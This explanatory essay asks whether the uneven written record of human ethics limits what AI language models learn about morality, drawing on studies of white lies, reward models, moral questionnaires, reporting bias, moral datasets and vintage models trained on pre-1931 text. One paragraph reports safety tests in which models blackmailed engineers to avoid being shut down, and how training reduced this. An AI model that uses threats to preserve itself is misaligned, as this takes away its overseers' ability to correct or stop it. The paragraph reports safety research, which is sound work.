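# Does poorly recorded human ethics limit what AI systems learn about morality?

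## What does it mean for a model to learn morality from text?

AI language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn about right and wrong mostly from text that people have written. This text includes moral philosophy, advice columns and forum arguments, and it is an uneven record of how people live by their ethics. Researchers disagree about how much this limits what the models learn about morality, and about whether a system that understood the world much better than people do would therefore understand human values better.

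A friend bakes a bad cake and asks how it tasted. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, gave this scene and similar ones about poems and presentations to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each scene stated the speaker's real opinion, from one to five stars, and offered eight possible replies: four descriptive words and their negations. Yoon and colleagues had earlier tested people on such scenes. Those who wanted to be both kind and informative tended to answer indirectly, calling a one-star cake "not amazing". The models leaned more towards plain information, especially the versions that reasoned before replying.

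No programmer wrote a rule about cakes, so the answer came from somewhere in the model's training. It may have come from the many texts in which people praise bad cooking, with or without being caught, or from deliberate instruction. In January 2026, Anthropic released an updated "constitution", a document that sets out the character it wants its Claude models to have (Axios, 2026, *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*). In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic acknowledges that many people approve of white lies, such as claiming to love a gift one dislikes, but asks Claude not to tell even those.

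### Corpus, pretraining and post-training

A corpus is the text a model trains on. Developers split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Large models can train on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens from sources such as books, websites and scientific papers, according to Aalto University's course notes, *Pre-training and Fine-tuning*. OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, trained on about 1.3 billion tokens, according to Columbia University's *Pretraining*.

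Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "He swallowed and told her it was delicious." After processing the text up to "it was", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "delicious" slightly more probable in that context. It does not check whether the food was delicious or whether he should have said so. It would adjust the model in the same way to predict the words of a passage defending cruelty.

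Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is right. The model can still learn distinct outlooks rather than a simple average of opinion. An etiquette columnist and a restaurant critic would finish the same sentence differently, and a model that predicts both well has learned something about each outlook without adopting either.

Post-training is the later and much smaller stage that shapes how the model answers and acts. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes its usual two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on chosen examples of instructions and good responses. In preference optimisation, they use pairs of responses, one of which a rater preferred. A common method trains a separate reward model to score answers as the raters would, then adjusts the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty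 for moving too far from where it started. Developers may also train on written principles, as Anthropic does with its constitution.

That penalty matters for the question of where moral views come from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the idealised result of this kind of training:

P(answer after) ∝ P(answer before) × exp(β × reward)

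Here β sets how strongly the reward counts. Because the formula multiplies the old probability instead of replacing it, an answer the model almost never gave before needs a very high reward to become common.

Christian and colleagues also found that reward models, which developers use to correct a model's values, already have leanings from pretraining. Developers build reward models on top of existing language models, and the study compared ten, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. When the prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". A Llama-based one favored "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The pretrained Gemma and Llama models showed a matching difference before any post-training.

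Bhatia and colleagues reached a different result when they asked small Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on contested topics and tracked the stance of the answers during post-training. Fine-tuning one Llama model on a set of real chatbot conversations raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on another popular dataset moved it towards supporting immigration. Preference optimisation then changed the models' stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values.

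These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Bhatia and colleagues measured stances in written answers and left out pretraining, while Christian and colleagues measured how models rank single words. Post-training can quickly change a model's answers on immigration while leaving older leanings in place. The bad-cake experiment also suggests that older leanings can persist. Murthy and colleagues trained two open models with two sets of feedback and two methods, and the choice of starting model had a more lasting effect on the balance between honesty and kindness than the feedback or the method did. But the starting models had already been through some post-training, so the experiment does not show that the whole effect came from the corpus.

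### Predicting, judging and acting

To say that a model "has learned morality" can mean at least three things, and the cake separates them.

The model may have learned to predict people's moral judgments. For example, people often tell white lies and mostly forgive them. Participants in *From vulnerability to duplicity* reported telling an average of 2.89 white lies a day. *I Like the Food You Made!* reviews research in which people find selfish lies less acceptable than lies told for another person's benefit, some of which they hardly count as lies. If a model answers that most people would praise a cake they disliked, and that most would see nothing wrong with this, its answer is correct, and a survey can confirm it.

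Models are imperfect even at this. *TactfulToM* (2025), a test built around white lies, found that leading models understood these lies less well than people did, especially the emotional reason for telling them. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), models stood in for survey respondents and rated the motives of a whistleblower. They reproduced the general human pattern, but the four frontier models rated the whistleblower who reported as more concerned for others than human respondents did, by 0.59 to 1.59 points on the rating scale.

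Moral competence means noticing which considerations matter and reaching a verdict because of them, as opposed to giving the expected verdict. Whether to praise a friend's cake depends on things like whether she plans to sell cakes on Saturday, or whether she has had a terrible week and only wants company. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) makes an analogy with arithmetic. A system that modelled people's answers perfectly would reproduce their mistakes, including the common belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and we wouldn't say it understood division.

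A test scored by majority opinion can penalise good judgement. If most people accept a lie that will cost a friend her savings, a model that objects loses marks. Philosophers distinguish descriptive ethics, the study of what people judge right, from normative ethics, the study of what is right, but researchers often lose track of the difference. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found several that set out to describe people's judgements but ended up using their models to judge new cases. The University of Alabama at Birmingham reported on a 2026 *Nature* paper in which May, of that university, and researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue that current tests also fall short of proving that a model is morally competent.

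A model that judges well may still not act on its judgement. It might hold that a friend deserves the truth about her cake, yet gush over a weak poem when it is the one replying to a user who hopes for praise. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures this gap by giving a model the same scenario twice, once as an observer who judges and once as an agent whose action the researchers log. Psychologists have studied the same gap in people since at least a 1980 review by Blasi. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap in models widens sharply once they work as autonomous agents.

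Anthropic's experience suggests that later training can reduce misconduct that originates in pretraining. In fictional test scenarios, some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, in up to 96% of runs for Claude Opus 4. *Teaching Claude why* traces most of this behaviour to the pretrained model, which later training in ordinary chat had failed to correct. Training on examples of a model behaving well in similar scenarios cut the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. Examples of the model advising users on their own dilemmas worked as well with far less data. This result is more telling because those examples contained no actions by the model. Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have not resorted to blackmail in the test, but Anthropic still calls the alignment of highly intelligent models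 an unsolved problem.

### Two meanings of "poorly encoded"

People who worry about what models learn sometimes say that ethics is poorly encoded in text. They may be criticizing human practice or the written record of it.

On one reading, human moral practice is itself confused. People teach their children not to lie, tell two or three white lies a day, and resent some of those told to them. If there is no consistent view behind this behaviour, a perfect transcript of human life would be as muddled as the internet, and more text would not help.

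On the other reading, the practice is sound but text records it badly. Many people handle the cake well through timing, tone and what they know about the friend, but almost none of that gets written down. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a benchmark for moral reasoning, notes that openly moral language is uncommon in everyday interactions. People have little reason to write about an exchange that goes smoothly, whereas a friend who finds out and feels betrayed may well post the story on a forum.

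The same fact can suggest either that human ethics is badly recorded or that the practice itself is confused. That people condemn lying and tell white lies may show hypocrisy, or it may show a rule with a well-understood exception that nobody bothers to spell out. Anthropic's constitution has room for both readings. It says that many people with little interest in moral theory are wise and skilful in real situations, which is a reason to trust the practice, but it also acknowledges that Anthropic's own understanding of ethics is limited and that its people often fall short of their ideals. A bad record calls for better evidence of what people do, or better inference from the existing evidence, whereas confused practice needs someone or something to improve on it.

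### Whether knowing the world better would help

Suppose a system understood the world far better than any person. It could predict how the friend would feel tonight and next month, how likely she was to discover the lie, and what would happen to her baking. Would it also understand better what to tell her? Anthropic hopes for something like this. It does not want to force Claude's ethics to fit human flaws, and it writes that where Claude sees "further and more truly than we do", Claude may help people see better.

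Greater knowledge would surely improve prediction, since people's judgements are part of the world. Whether it would do more than that depends largely on what is wrong with the record. If text records sound practice poorly, a system that understands people well might reconstruct that practice, much as a historian reconstructs a trade from its account books. If the practice itself is confused, the system would predict the confusion more accurately. Two people can also agree about everything that will happen to the friend and still disagree about how much honesty should weigh against her feelings, and it is unclear what further fact would settle their disagreement. Calling either answer "better" requires a standard other than agreement with present opinion. Even with such a standard, a system could know what it ought to do and do something else.

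### Moral Foundations Theory

To test any of this, researchers need a way to describe a moral outlook, and many borrow one from psychology. Moral Foundations Theory holds that people everywhere share a few innate kinds of moral concern, which cultures then develop differently. The usual list has five: care concerns suffering, fairness concerns cheating, loyalty concerns the group, authority concerns rank and order, and purity (also called sanctity) concerns ideals of cleanliness and self-control. According to *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), feelings of disgust and reverence foster these ideals. Psychologists call care and fairness "individualizing" foundations and the other three "binding" ones. American liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives value all five more equally, according to *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large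 Language Models* (2025).

The standard instrument is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Graham, Haidt and Nosek designed in 2011. Its common version has 30 items, six for each foundation, and respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong or how much they agree with a statement. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) describes a scoring method that gives each foundation a total between 6 and 36. A revised version of the questionnaire has 36 items and replaces fairness with equality and proportionality. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) gave this version to four models in eight languages. In a related set of vignettes, people rate how wrong particular acts are.

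Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, report complaints that the theory takes a European and American view of morality and that its choice of foundations is arbitrary. Honesty, for example, has no foundation of its own, so the theory is awkward to apply to the cake. Answers from 1,282 Norwegians also raise doubt about whether the five foundations are distinct. Scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.67 within the individualizing pair and within the binding group, but only at 0.08 to 0.37 across the two groups. That looks more like two broad concerns than five separate ones, at least in Norway.

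Vida and colleagues point out that Moral Foundations Theory, which 49 of the 92 papers they reviewed relied on, describes how people make moral judgments and does not address whether those judgments are correct. A model that scores like the average Norwegian on the theory's questionnaire therefore matches the average Norwegian's judgments at best, whether or not those judgments are right. The scores may not show even that much, because a questionnaire written for people may not measure anything stable in a model. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that the same models' apparent moral profiles changed with the language when they were given the questionnaire in six languages, and it does not treat the scores as direct evidence of the models' internal values.

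## How well does written text record human ethical practice?

The broadest criticism of the written record comes from Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that modern moral language consists of fragments of traditions that its speakers no longer understand. If he was right, a model that learned everything people write about right and wrong would learn only those fragments.

### MacIntyre's ruined sciences

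MacIntyre asks readers to imagine that the public blames scientists for a series of environmental disasters. Rioters burn laboratories and lynch physicists. A Know-Nothing movement takes power, ends science teaching and imprisons or executes the remaining scientists. Later, people try to revive science, but they have only experiments without the theory that gave them meaning, half-chapters from books and single charred pages. They call what they piece together physics, chemistry and biology. Adults argue about relativity and phlogiston, and children recite the surviving parts of the periodic table. People use words like "neutrino" in fairly regular ways, and almost nobody realises that what they are doing is not science.

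*Can We Be Both Modern and Virtuous?* (Laidlaw, 2016) explains MacIntyre's hypothesis that moral language has lost the idea that once made sense of it. On MacIntyre's account, Aristotle and the Christian philosophers who followed him held that the purpose of the virtues is to take people from what they are to what they would be if they fulfilled their nature. Enlightenment philosophers gave up this purpose but kept the rules, and they all failed to justify them from human nature alone. MacIntyre thinks this is why one side of the abortion debate appeals to the sanctity of life and the other to the right to choose, and neither has an argument that the other must accept.

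In the parable's imaginary world, philosophers who analysed scientific language would never discover the disorder, because they would only be describing how people currently use the words. Similarly, a language model trained on that world's books would learn to discuss neutrinos as fluently as anyone there, and a test comparing its usage with other people's would show nothing wrong.

Laidlaw, an anthropologist who admires much of MacIntyre's thought, argues that the parable does not describe real history. Nothing in the past corresponds to the destruction of science, and MacIntyre does not explain how he alone escaped the confusion. MacIntyre also claims that modern people no longer see what is wrong with manipulating one another, and he expects his readers to find this disturbing. Laidlaw's best argument is that readers would hardly understand the complaint if the claim were true of them.

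Martha Nussbaum, who reviewed a later book of MacIntyre's in The New York Review of Books in 1989, doubted that the moral unity he thought lost had ever existed. Aristotle, one of MacIntyre's heroes, reported that people agree on the name of the good life, *eudaimonia*, but on nothing else about it. Jeffrey Stout replied to MacIntyre in a 1988 book. According to EBSCO's *Ethics After Babel by Jeffrey Stout*, he accepted that modern societies speak many moral languages but denied that this makes argument futile. One of his examples is Martin Luther King Jr., who joined the Bible's promised land to the Declaration of Independence in a single speech.

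These objections seriously weaken the claim that moral words have become empty. They do less to weaken the more modest claim that people draw on several traditions at once and have no agreed way to rank them when they conflict. A model could learn that disagreement accurately. It would also have more material than the survivors in the parable, since libraries still hold long works by Aristotle and Aquinas, which MacIntyre used to reconstruct what he thought was missing. But he also held that people discover what is good only by joining a community with a shared understanding of it, and if that is right, reading is not enough.

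### Skill that nobody writes down

MacIntyre often used games to explain this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* retells his story of a child who learns chess to win candy. As long as the child wants only the candy, cheating makes sense. Once the child wants what chess itself offers, such as a certain kind of strategic thinking, cheating is pointless. Someone who has never played would have trouble seeing what the child now wants. In a later book, MacIntyre describes a hockey player in the closing seconds of a game who passes to a better-placed teammate. As Laidlaw reads the passage, the player passes before realising that he could have taken the shot.

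Much everyday decency depends on details that people rarely record. A host notices that one guest has not spoken for ten minutes and asks her about something she knows well. Another host, equally kind, does the same thing a little too loudly, and the guest wishes he hadn't. The difference lies in timing, tone and what each host noticed, and neither would write it down. If somebody did, they would probably write "he drew her into the conversation", which fits both.

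Research on moral conduct is also limited. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, a critique of a widely used test for language models, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) doubt that people who act well do so by applying general theories. They cite a 2019 review of more than 1,200 psychology papers, in which Ellemers and colleagues argued that psychologists have had far more success studying how people think about morality than how they behave. A model trained on all of those papers would learn more from them about moral thinking than about moral behavior.

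Still, not all of ethics is tacit. Laidlaw objects that the hockey player is a poor picture of virtue as Aristotle understood it, since Aristotle's good person reflects and chooses the good action because it is good. People who choose for a reason can usually state it, at least roughly. Hockey also has a fixed aim, whereas the host has to decide whether the quiet guest wants company. Text probably leaves out more of how people notice what matters in a situation than of the principles they act on.

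### Reporting bias

Writers also leave out things they could easily put into words. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times, although people hug far more often than they murder. "Was late" outnumbered "was on time" by more than 15 to 1. The counts are crude, since a writer can describe a punctual person without using the words "was on time", but they illustrate reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them.

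Gordon and Van Durme trace the gap between what people write and what happens to two habits. People try to be informative, so they leave out what the listener already knows, such as that a man has two legs. They also write about what interests them. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about 100,000 times and aeroplanes 83 times, but web writers mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

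People write little about kept promises, whether small ones like being on time or larger ones. They write almost nothing about spouses who stay faithful or neighbours who return the ladder, but a great deal about affairs and feuds. A reader who judged people by how often each behaviour appears in text would think them much worse than they are. Current chatbots do not simply make this mistake, since the frontier models that rated the whistleblower's motives erred in the opposite direction, perhaps because of post-training.

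Even before post-training, models need not reproduce how often their training text mentions things. In Google's collection of books, "green banana" is much more common than "yellow banana", and RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, ranked green as the usual colour of bananas. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested models of many sizes on the colours of 521 objects (*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, 2022). For the 198 objects with one typical colour, picking the colour that books mention most often was right 44% of the time, and earlier small models did no better. Given five worked examples, the largest GPT-3 model reached 82% and Google's largest PaLM model 81%.

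*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) concludes from earlier studies that large models overcome reporting bias only to some extent. It also mentions that people can pick up the bias from language. For example, blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals are consistent with the patchy information in how sighted people talk.

Colour is an easy case, though, because many sentences depend on bananas being yellow, and their colour is easy to check. It is harder to know whether the unwritten parts of good conduct leave as many traces in text.

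### Verdicts without reasons

When people do write down a moral judgement, they often leave out the reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, MacIntyre described Polynesians who told European visitors that certain acts were taboo but could not explain why, because they had lost the practical justification for their customs. He thought that many modern Europeans who call something "immoral" cannot explain why either.

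The datasets that researchers build to teach or test moral judgement often omit the reasons for the judgements too. *Scruples* (2020), a collection of 32,000 real-life anecdotes, reduces each comment from an online community to a label, such as whether the anecdote's author or the other person was in the wrong. For another part of the collection, crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay, picked the less ethical of two actions, but the dataset does not record their reasons. In one case, telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library got all five votes as the less ethical action, and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs got none.

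The best-known collection is ETHICS, which contains more than 130,000 short scenarios and was introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). In one scenario, reprinted in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), someone feeds a neighbour's dog expired meat. If the label were "clearly wrong", the reason could be that the meat might make the dog ill, or that the neighbour had not agreed. The label would not show whether fresh meat would have been fine. A system that learned only the label would have to guess, and its answer to the next case may depend on that guess.

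Hendrycks and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting scenarios that differ in one detail. In one pair, a customer who gets too much change either knowingly leaves with it or returns it at once, and only returning it counts as honest. Such pairs suggest the reason for a judgment without stating it.

Some items in ETHICS leave out information that anyone would need to answer them. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both trained as philosophers, relabelled 100 random items from each of three parts of the dataset. They judged that 17% of the items on utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about the most well-being, and 8% of the items on duties needed more context for a correct answer. Separately, a reader could answer 18% of the duty items just by knowing what is physically impossible.

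### Who writes and who labels

ETHICS also shows that a large set of moral labels can come from only a few kinds of people. Hendrycks and colleagues collected their data from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For the part on utilitarianism, workers wrote pairs of events and ranked them by how pleasant a typical person from the US would find them. Longer cases came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong.

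The team then removed most of the disagreement. It avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment, discarded scenarios on which workers disagreed, and kept a Reddit post only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. This filtering was sensible because the team wanted clear cases for testing models, and it gathered about 1,000 disputed cases separately. But the main set does not represent the range of moral opinion, even in the three countries.

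Other people do not always agree with the labels that were kept. Indian annotators matched them 93.9% of the time on the test of everyday morality, but the builders had chosen those cases for being uncontroversial. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin disagreed with the crowdworkers' ranking in 19% of the utilitarian pairs they checked. Some of these disagreements may be mistakes by either side, and the percentages alone do not distinguish mistakes from real differences of outlook.

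Researchers also reuse the same labels. Alizadeh and colleagues describe the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines about 1.7 million judgements from ETHICS and several other collections. One of these is *Moral Stories* (2020), whose contributors were roughly balanced by gender, age and economic class but wrote mainly in mainstream US English. The Norm Bank supplied the training data for Delphi, a 2021 system that gives moral verdicts on situations that users describe. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that Delphi's judgements centre on the English-speaking culture of the twenty-first-century United States, and that its developers called the data diverse without an analysis to show it. The 1.7 million judgements therefore represent far fewer than 1.7 million independent points of view.

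A pretraining corpus is much broader than any of these sets, but its content also depends on who writes. Most people who have ever lived left no writing, and much of what survives about slaves and servants was written by people who had power over them.

### What text preserves indirectly

Labels and forum posts are a small part of what people have written about how to live. A court judgment normally sets out the facts, the arguments on each side and the judge's reasons. Advice columnists sometimes suggest exactly what to say to a difficult relative. The Talmud preserves the arguments of rabbis whose views did not prevail.

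Novelists describe the kind of noticing that separated the two hosts. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, Emma jokes at a picnic about how dull Miss Bates is, and Mr Knightley later explains why the joke was cruel. Miss Bates is poor and likely to become poorer, and other people follow Emma's lead in how they treat her. The reader gets the remark, its effect and the reasons against it.

Old books can still teach readers about ethical practice. Nussbaum argues that modern readers understand a Homeric hero's fear of death and share Euripides' perplexity about love, so there is common ground to reason from. She also quotes Aristotle, who called a law in the city of Cyme extremely stupid because it let a prosecutor in a homicide case win automatically if he produced enough witnesses from among his own relations. The passage records both a practice and a criticism of it, and readers can easily work out the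 reason for the criticism.

Writers also reveal what they take for granted. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. Readers can infer norms in the same way, since "She read my diary, but I didn't mind" implies that people usually mind. Reporting bias may even help, because complaints about lateness are good evidence that people are supposed to be on time, even though they give a misleading idea of how often people are late.

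An experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues gives some support to the idea that models recover a good deal of human ethical practice from text. They used pretrained models with no post-training and no human labels. Their algorithm searched for a set of verdicts that were consistent with one another and that the model could easily predict from one another. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 67% to 96% on the everyday-morality items of ETHICS, but only from 49% to 60% on the utilitarian comparisons.

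The pretrained model seems to have already learned most of what the crowdworkers would say about everyday cases, although simple questions did not bring it out. ETHICS has been public since 2020, so some of its items may have been in the training text. Accuracy here means only agreement with the crowdworkers, including any mistakes they made.

### Which defects more data can cure

Suppose 1,001 writers judge the same moral case independently, and that the case has a right answer. Each writer has a 60% chance of getting it right. One misreads the story and another is in a bad mood, but these are random errors, which fall in no particular direction. The probability that most of the writers are right is the sum of the probabilities that exactly 501 are right, exactly 502, and so on:

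P(majority right) = Σ C(1001, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 501 to 1,001

Here C(1001, k) is the number of ways to choose k writers out of 1,001. The majority has less than a one in ten billion chance of being wrong.

Now suppose the writers are judging whether a husband may take his wife's earnings, in a society where most people think he may. If that is the wrong answer, a shared prejudice has lowered each writer's chance of being right to, say, 40%. The writers are still independent, but they now tend to make the same error. The same calculation with 0.4 and 0.6 swapped gives the majority less than one chance in ten billion of being right.

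| Number of writers | Majority right, if each is right with probability 0.6 | Majority right, if each is right with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

Counting alone cannot show which column applies. If about 600 of the writers approve of what the husband does, he may be in the right and the writers fairly reliable, or he may be in the wrong and the writers prejudiced. The counts would be the same either way, so adding a million more writers from the same society would measure the split more precisely but would not show which explanation is correct.

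More data of the same kind corrects for slips. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only Reddit posts on which at least 95% of voters agreed, which also removes most cases where slips could decide the verdict. But this rule would not remove verdicts based on a prejudice that nearly all the voters share.

Reporting bias is also a shared error, because nearly all writers leave out the ordinary. Ten times as much web text would probably still mention late people far more often than punctual ones. In the banana example, the improvement came from a better learner. Liu and colleagues note that models of different sizes in the same family generally train on the same data, and the larger ones did better.

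Correcting a shared prejudice requires different data, such as text by people who did not hold it, including the wives. Arguments can also help, because a reader can check whether the usual defence of the husband is consistent with what the same writers say about theft or fair wages. How much these checks can help depends on whether ethics has enough underlying order, which the philosophers David Wiggins and Bernard Williams doubted.

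During pretraining, a language model learns how often writers make each judgment, not just which judgment is most common. Suppose that 60% of writers continue "What he did was" with "fair" and 40% with "wrong". If the model gives "fair" probability q and "wrong" probability 1 − q, its average penalty is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is smallest when q is 0.6. If it then picks its words at random according to these probabilities, it calls what the husband did fair six times in ten, as a randomly chosen writer would.

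Developers or users can take the further step of setting the model to always choose the most likely answer, which has the same effect as the majority vote. The model then answers correctly in the cases that most writers judge correctly, and its answer defends the husband every time, even though it still gives "wrong" a probability of 40%.

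## How closely do a model's moral views follow its training text?

If most writers in a society share a prejudice, a model trained on their text will probably learn it too. This is hard to observe in ordinary models, because their training text mixes so many periods and outlooks that nobody can tell which texts a given view came from. Researchers have therefore studied the effect by changing the training text. Some have trained models only on old writing, and others have further trained modern models on text with a particular slant.

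### Vintage models

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. Prompting a modern model to answer like someone from 1900 would be much cheaper than training a vintage model, but Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove what a model has learned about later events. They compare the modern model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that showing a modern model samples of period prose did not make it write in period style. After further training on such prose, a modern model's output fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from genuine historical text. They tentatively concluded that a model may have to learn from period text from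 the start.

*Introducing talkie* describes a model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026. Talkie has 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because works published before it are in the public domain in the United States.

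Göttlich and colleagues at the University of Zurich built Ranke-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, was trained on 80 billion tokens, and comes in versions whose training text ends at different dates from 1913 to 1946 (Kocur, 2026, *Wieszcz-XIX*). In *History LLMs*, they write that such models reproduce the beliefs and moral judgements of their period more reliably than modern models prompted to do so, but they give no figures for this.

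Old print is poor training material because software has to read the scanned pages and makes many mistakes. In tests by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on machine-read pages reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie also scored below its "modern twin", a model of the same design trained the same amount on web text. Removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered closed about half the gap. Talkie is therefore less capable than its size suggests.

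To let people talk to talkie, the team turned etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias into question-and-answer examples and trained it on those. They then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's replies, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. This made talkie better at following instructions, but Levine and colleagues acknowledge that it brought in modern influence. After the process, an earlier, smaller version wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites.

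### Later text and missing voices

A vintage model's cutoff depends on library records, which are often wrong. A modern book can carry an old date, and a reprint of an old book can include a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus for signs of later writing, but the smaller talkie model still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. The 13-billion-parameter version learned some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany.

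In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) had more trouble with classical Chinese because the open collections give no publication dates. Liu first dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines, which assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of 502–557. After Liu re-dated the books, checks still found at least four works that seem to date from after 1840, and 2,741 notes that a 1924 editor had added to a medical classic. Kocur removed 3,733 suspect or duplicate documents from a corpus of Polish from 1800 to 1918, and estimates that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the remaining text is later than it should be.

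Small leaks of later text into the training data matter more for moral questions than you would expect from their size. A model trained on text about the United Nations may also have been trained on postwar condemnations of racism, so a modern-sounding opinion from it may not come from the earlier text at all.

The text that does belong to the period comes from a narrow group of people. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* describes a historian's tests of talkie before its release. When asked 70 times about its profession, age and home, talkie overwhelmingly described men, many of them in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and "gentleman". When asked 100 times what year it was, it gave a median answer of about 1860. One reply named James Buchanan as the current president and Lincoln as his likely successor.

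The historian also thinks the etiquette manuals made talkie converse more like someone in a late Victorian parlour, and suggests that training on records of London's Old Bailey criminal court would make the same underlying model sound very different. The model's apparent 1930 morality is therefore closer to a blend of what mostly male, well-off people published over several generations.

### Moral verdicts from before 1931

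In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) elicited moral judgements from talkie by having it complete sentences based on old survey questions. In 1936, for example, Gallup asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The researchers turned this into a sentence beginning "A married woman taking a paying job", with a blank for the verdict.

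The researchers drew candidates from a pool of about 420 wordings, mostly Gallup questions first asked between the 1930s and 1969, and from the General Social Survey, an American survey whose relevant questions begin in 1972. A question had to make sense to readers in 1930 and today. It also had to ask for a moral judgement, which ruled out a question about whether smoking causes lung cancer. The sentence could not contain a moral word, so when a 1969 question asked whether sex before marriage was wrong, the researchers kept the act and dropped "wrong". They chose twelve of the 41 questions that passed, on subjects including contraception, capital punishment, spanking, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, same-sex relations and whether a school should employ an openly homosexual teacher.

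Talkie took "For a woman to end a pregnancy" to mean giving birth, so the researchers changed it to "deliberately end a pregnancy". When they asked for a reason with the word "because", the model restated its verdict, so they had it give a one-word verdict first and then complete "The reason is that" in at most twelve words. They sampled each sentence 25 times and kept one answer, favouring the most common verdict. They ran the same sentences through OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for comparison. In 94 of 300 early answers, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side, so they made it choose between approval and disapproval.

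The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve subjects. Talkie called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful" on the grounds that racial differences are hostile to harmony. It called spanking a child "justifiable" as a way to prevent worse behaviour.

Talkie's verdicts were on the same side as the oldest available poll for five of the eight Gallup subjects. This is weak support for the idea that talkie reflects the views of its period, since random guessing would match at least five of eight more than a third of the time. Leaving out the 1962 abortion poll, which asked about a specific case, makes the result five of seven. Every poll is also later than the text, in some cases by decades. Where talkie and a poll disagree, opinion may have changed in between, or the people who got into print may never have thought like the people Gallup later interviewed. Yakura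 and colleagues therefore treat the match as evidence about the model's voice and do not claim that it shows what people in 1930 believed.

The ten disagreements with GPT-5.5 also deserve somewhat less weight. The researchers picked contested subjects and ranked the General Social Survey questions by how far opinion had moved, so they were bound to find differences. The models differ in size, style and training as well as in date, and a comparison with talkie's modern twin would have been cleaner. Talkie comes in a base version and a chat version, and the paper describes the one it used as instruction-tuned in one place but not in another. If it was the chat version, Claude helped shape the answers.

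Psychologists have found that people tend to think morality has declined, although repeated surveys suggest that it has not. In the paper's main experiment, 240 people in the United States and Britain guessed the verdicts and reasons of either talkie or GPT-5.5, and talked with the model before and after. On a seven-point scale, those who talked with talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good from 5.49 to 4.66. Those who talked with GPT-5.5 lowered it only from 5.54 to 5.39. Talkie's users had mostly asked it about women, race and homosexuality, where past attitudes are most likely to shock a modern reader, and this may have affected their view of how kind and honest people used to be.

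### Prejudice in Polish newspapers

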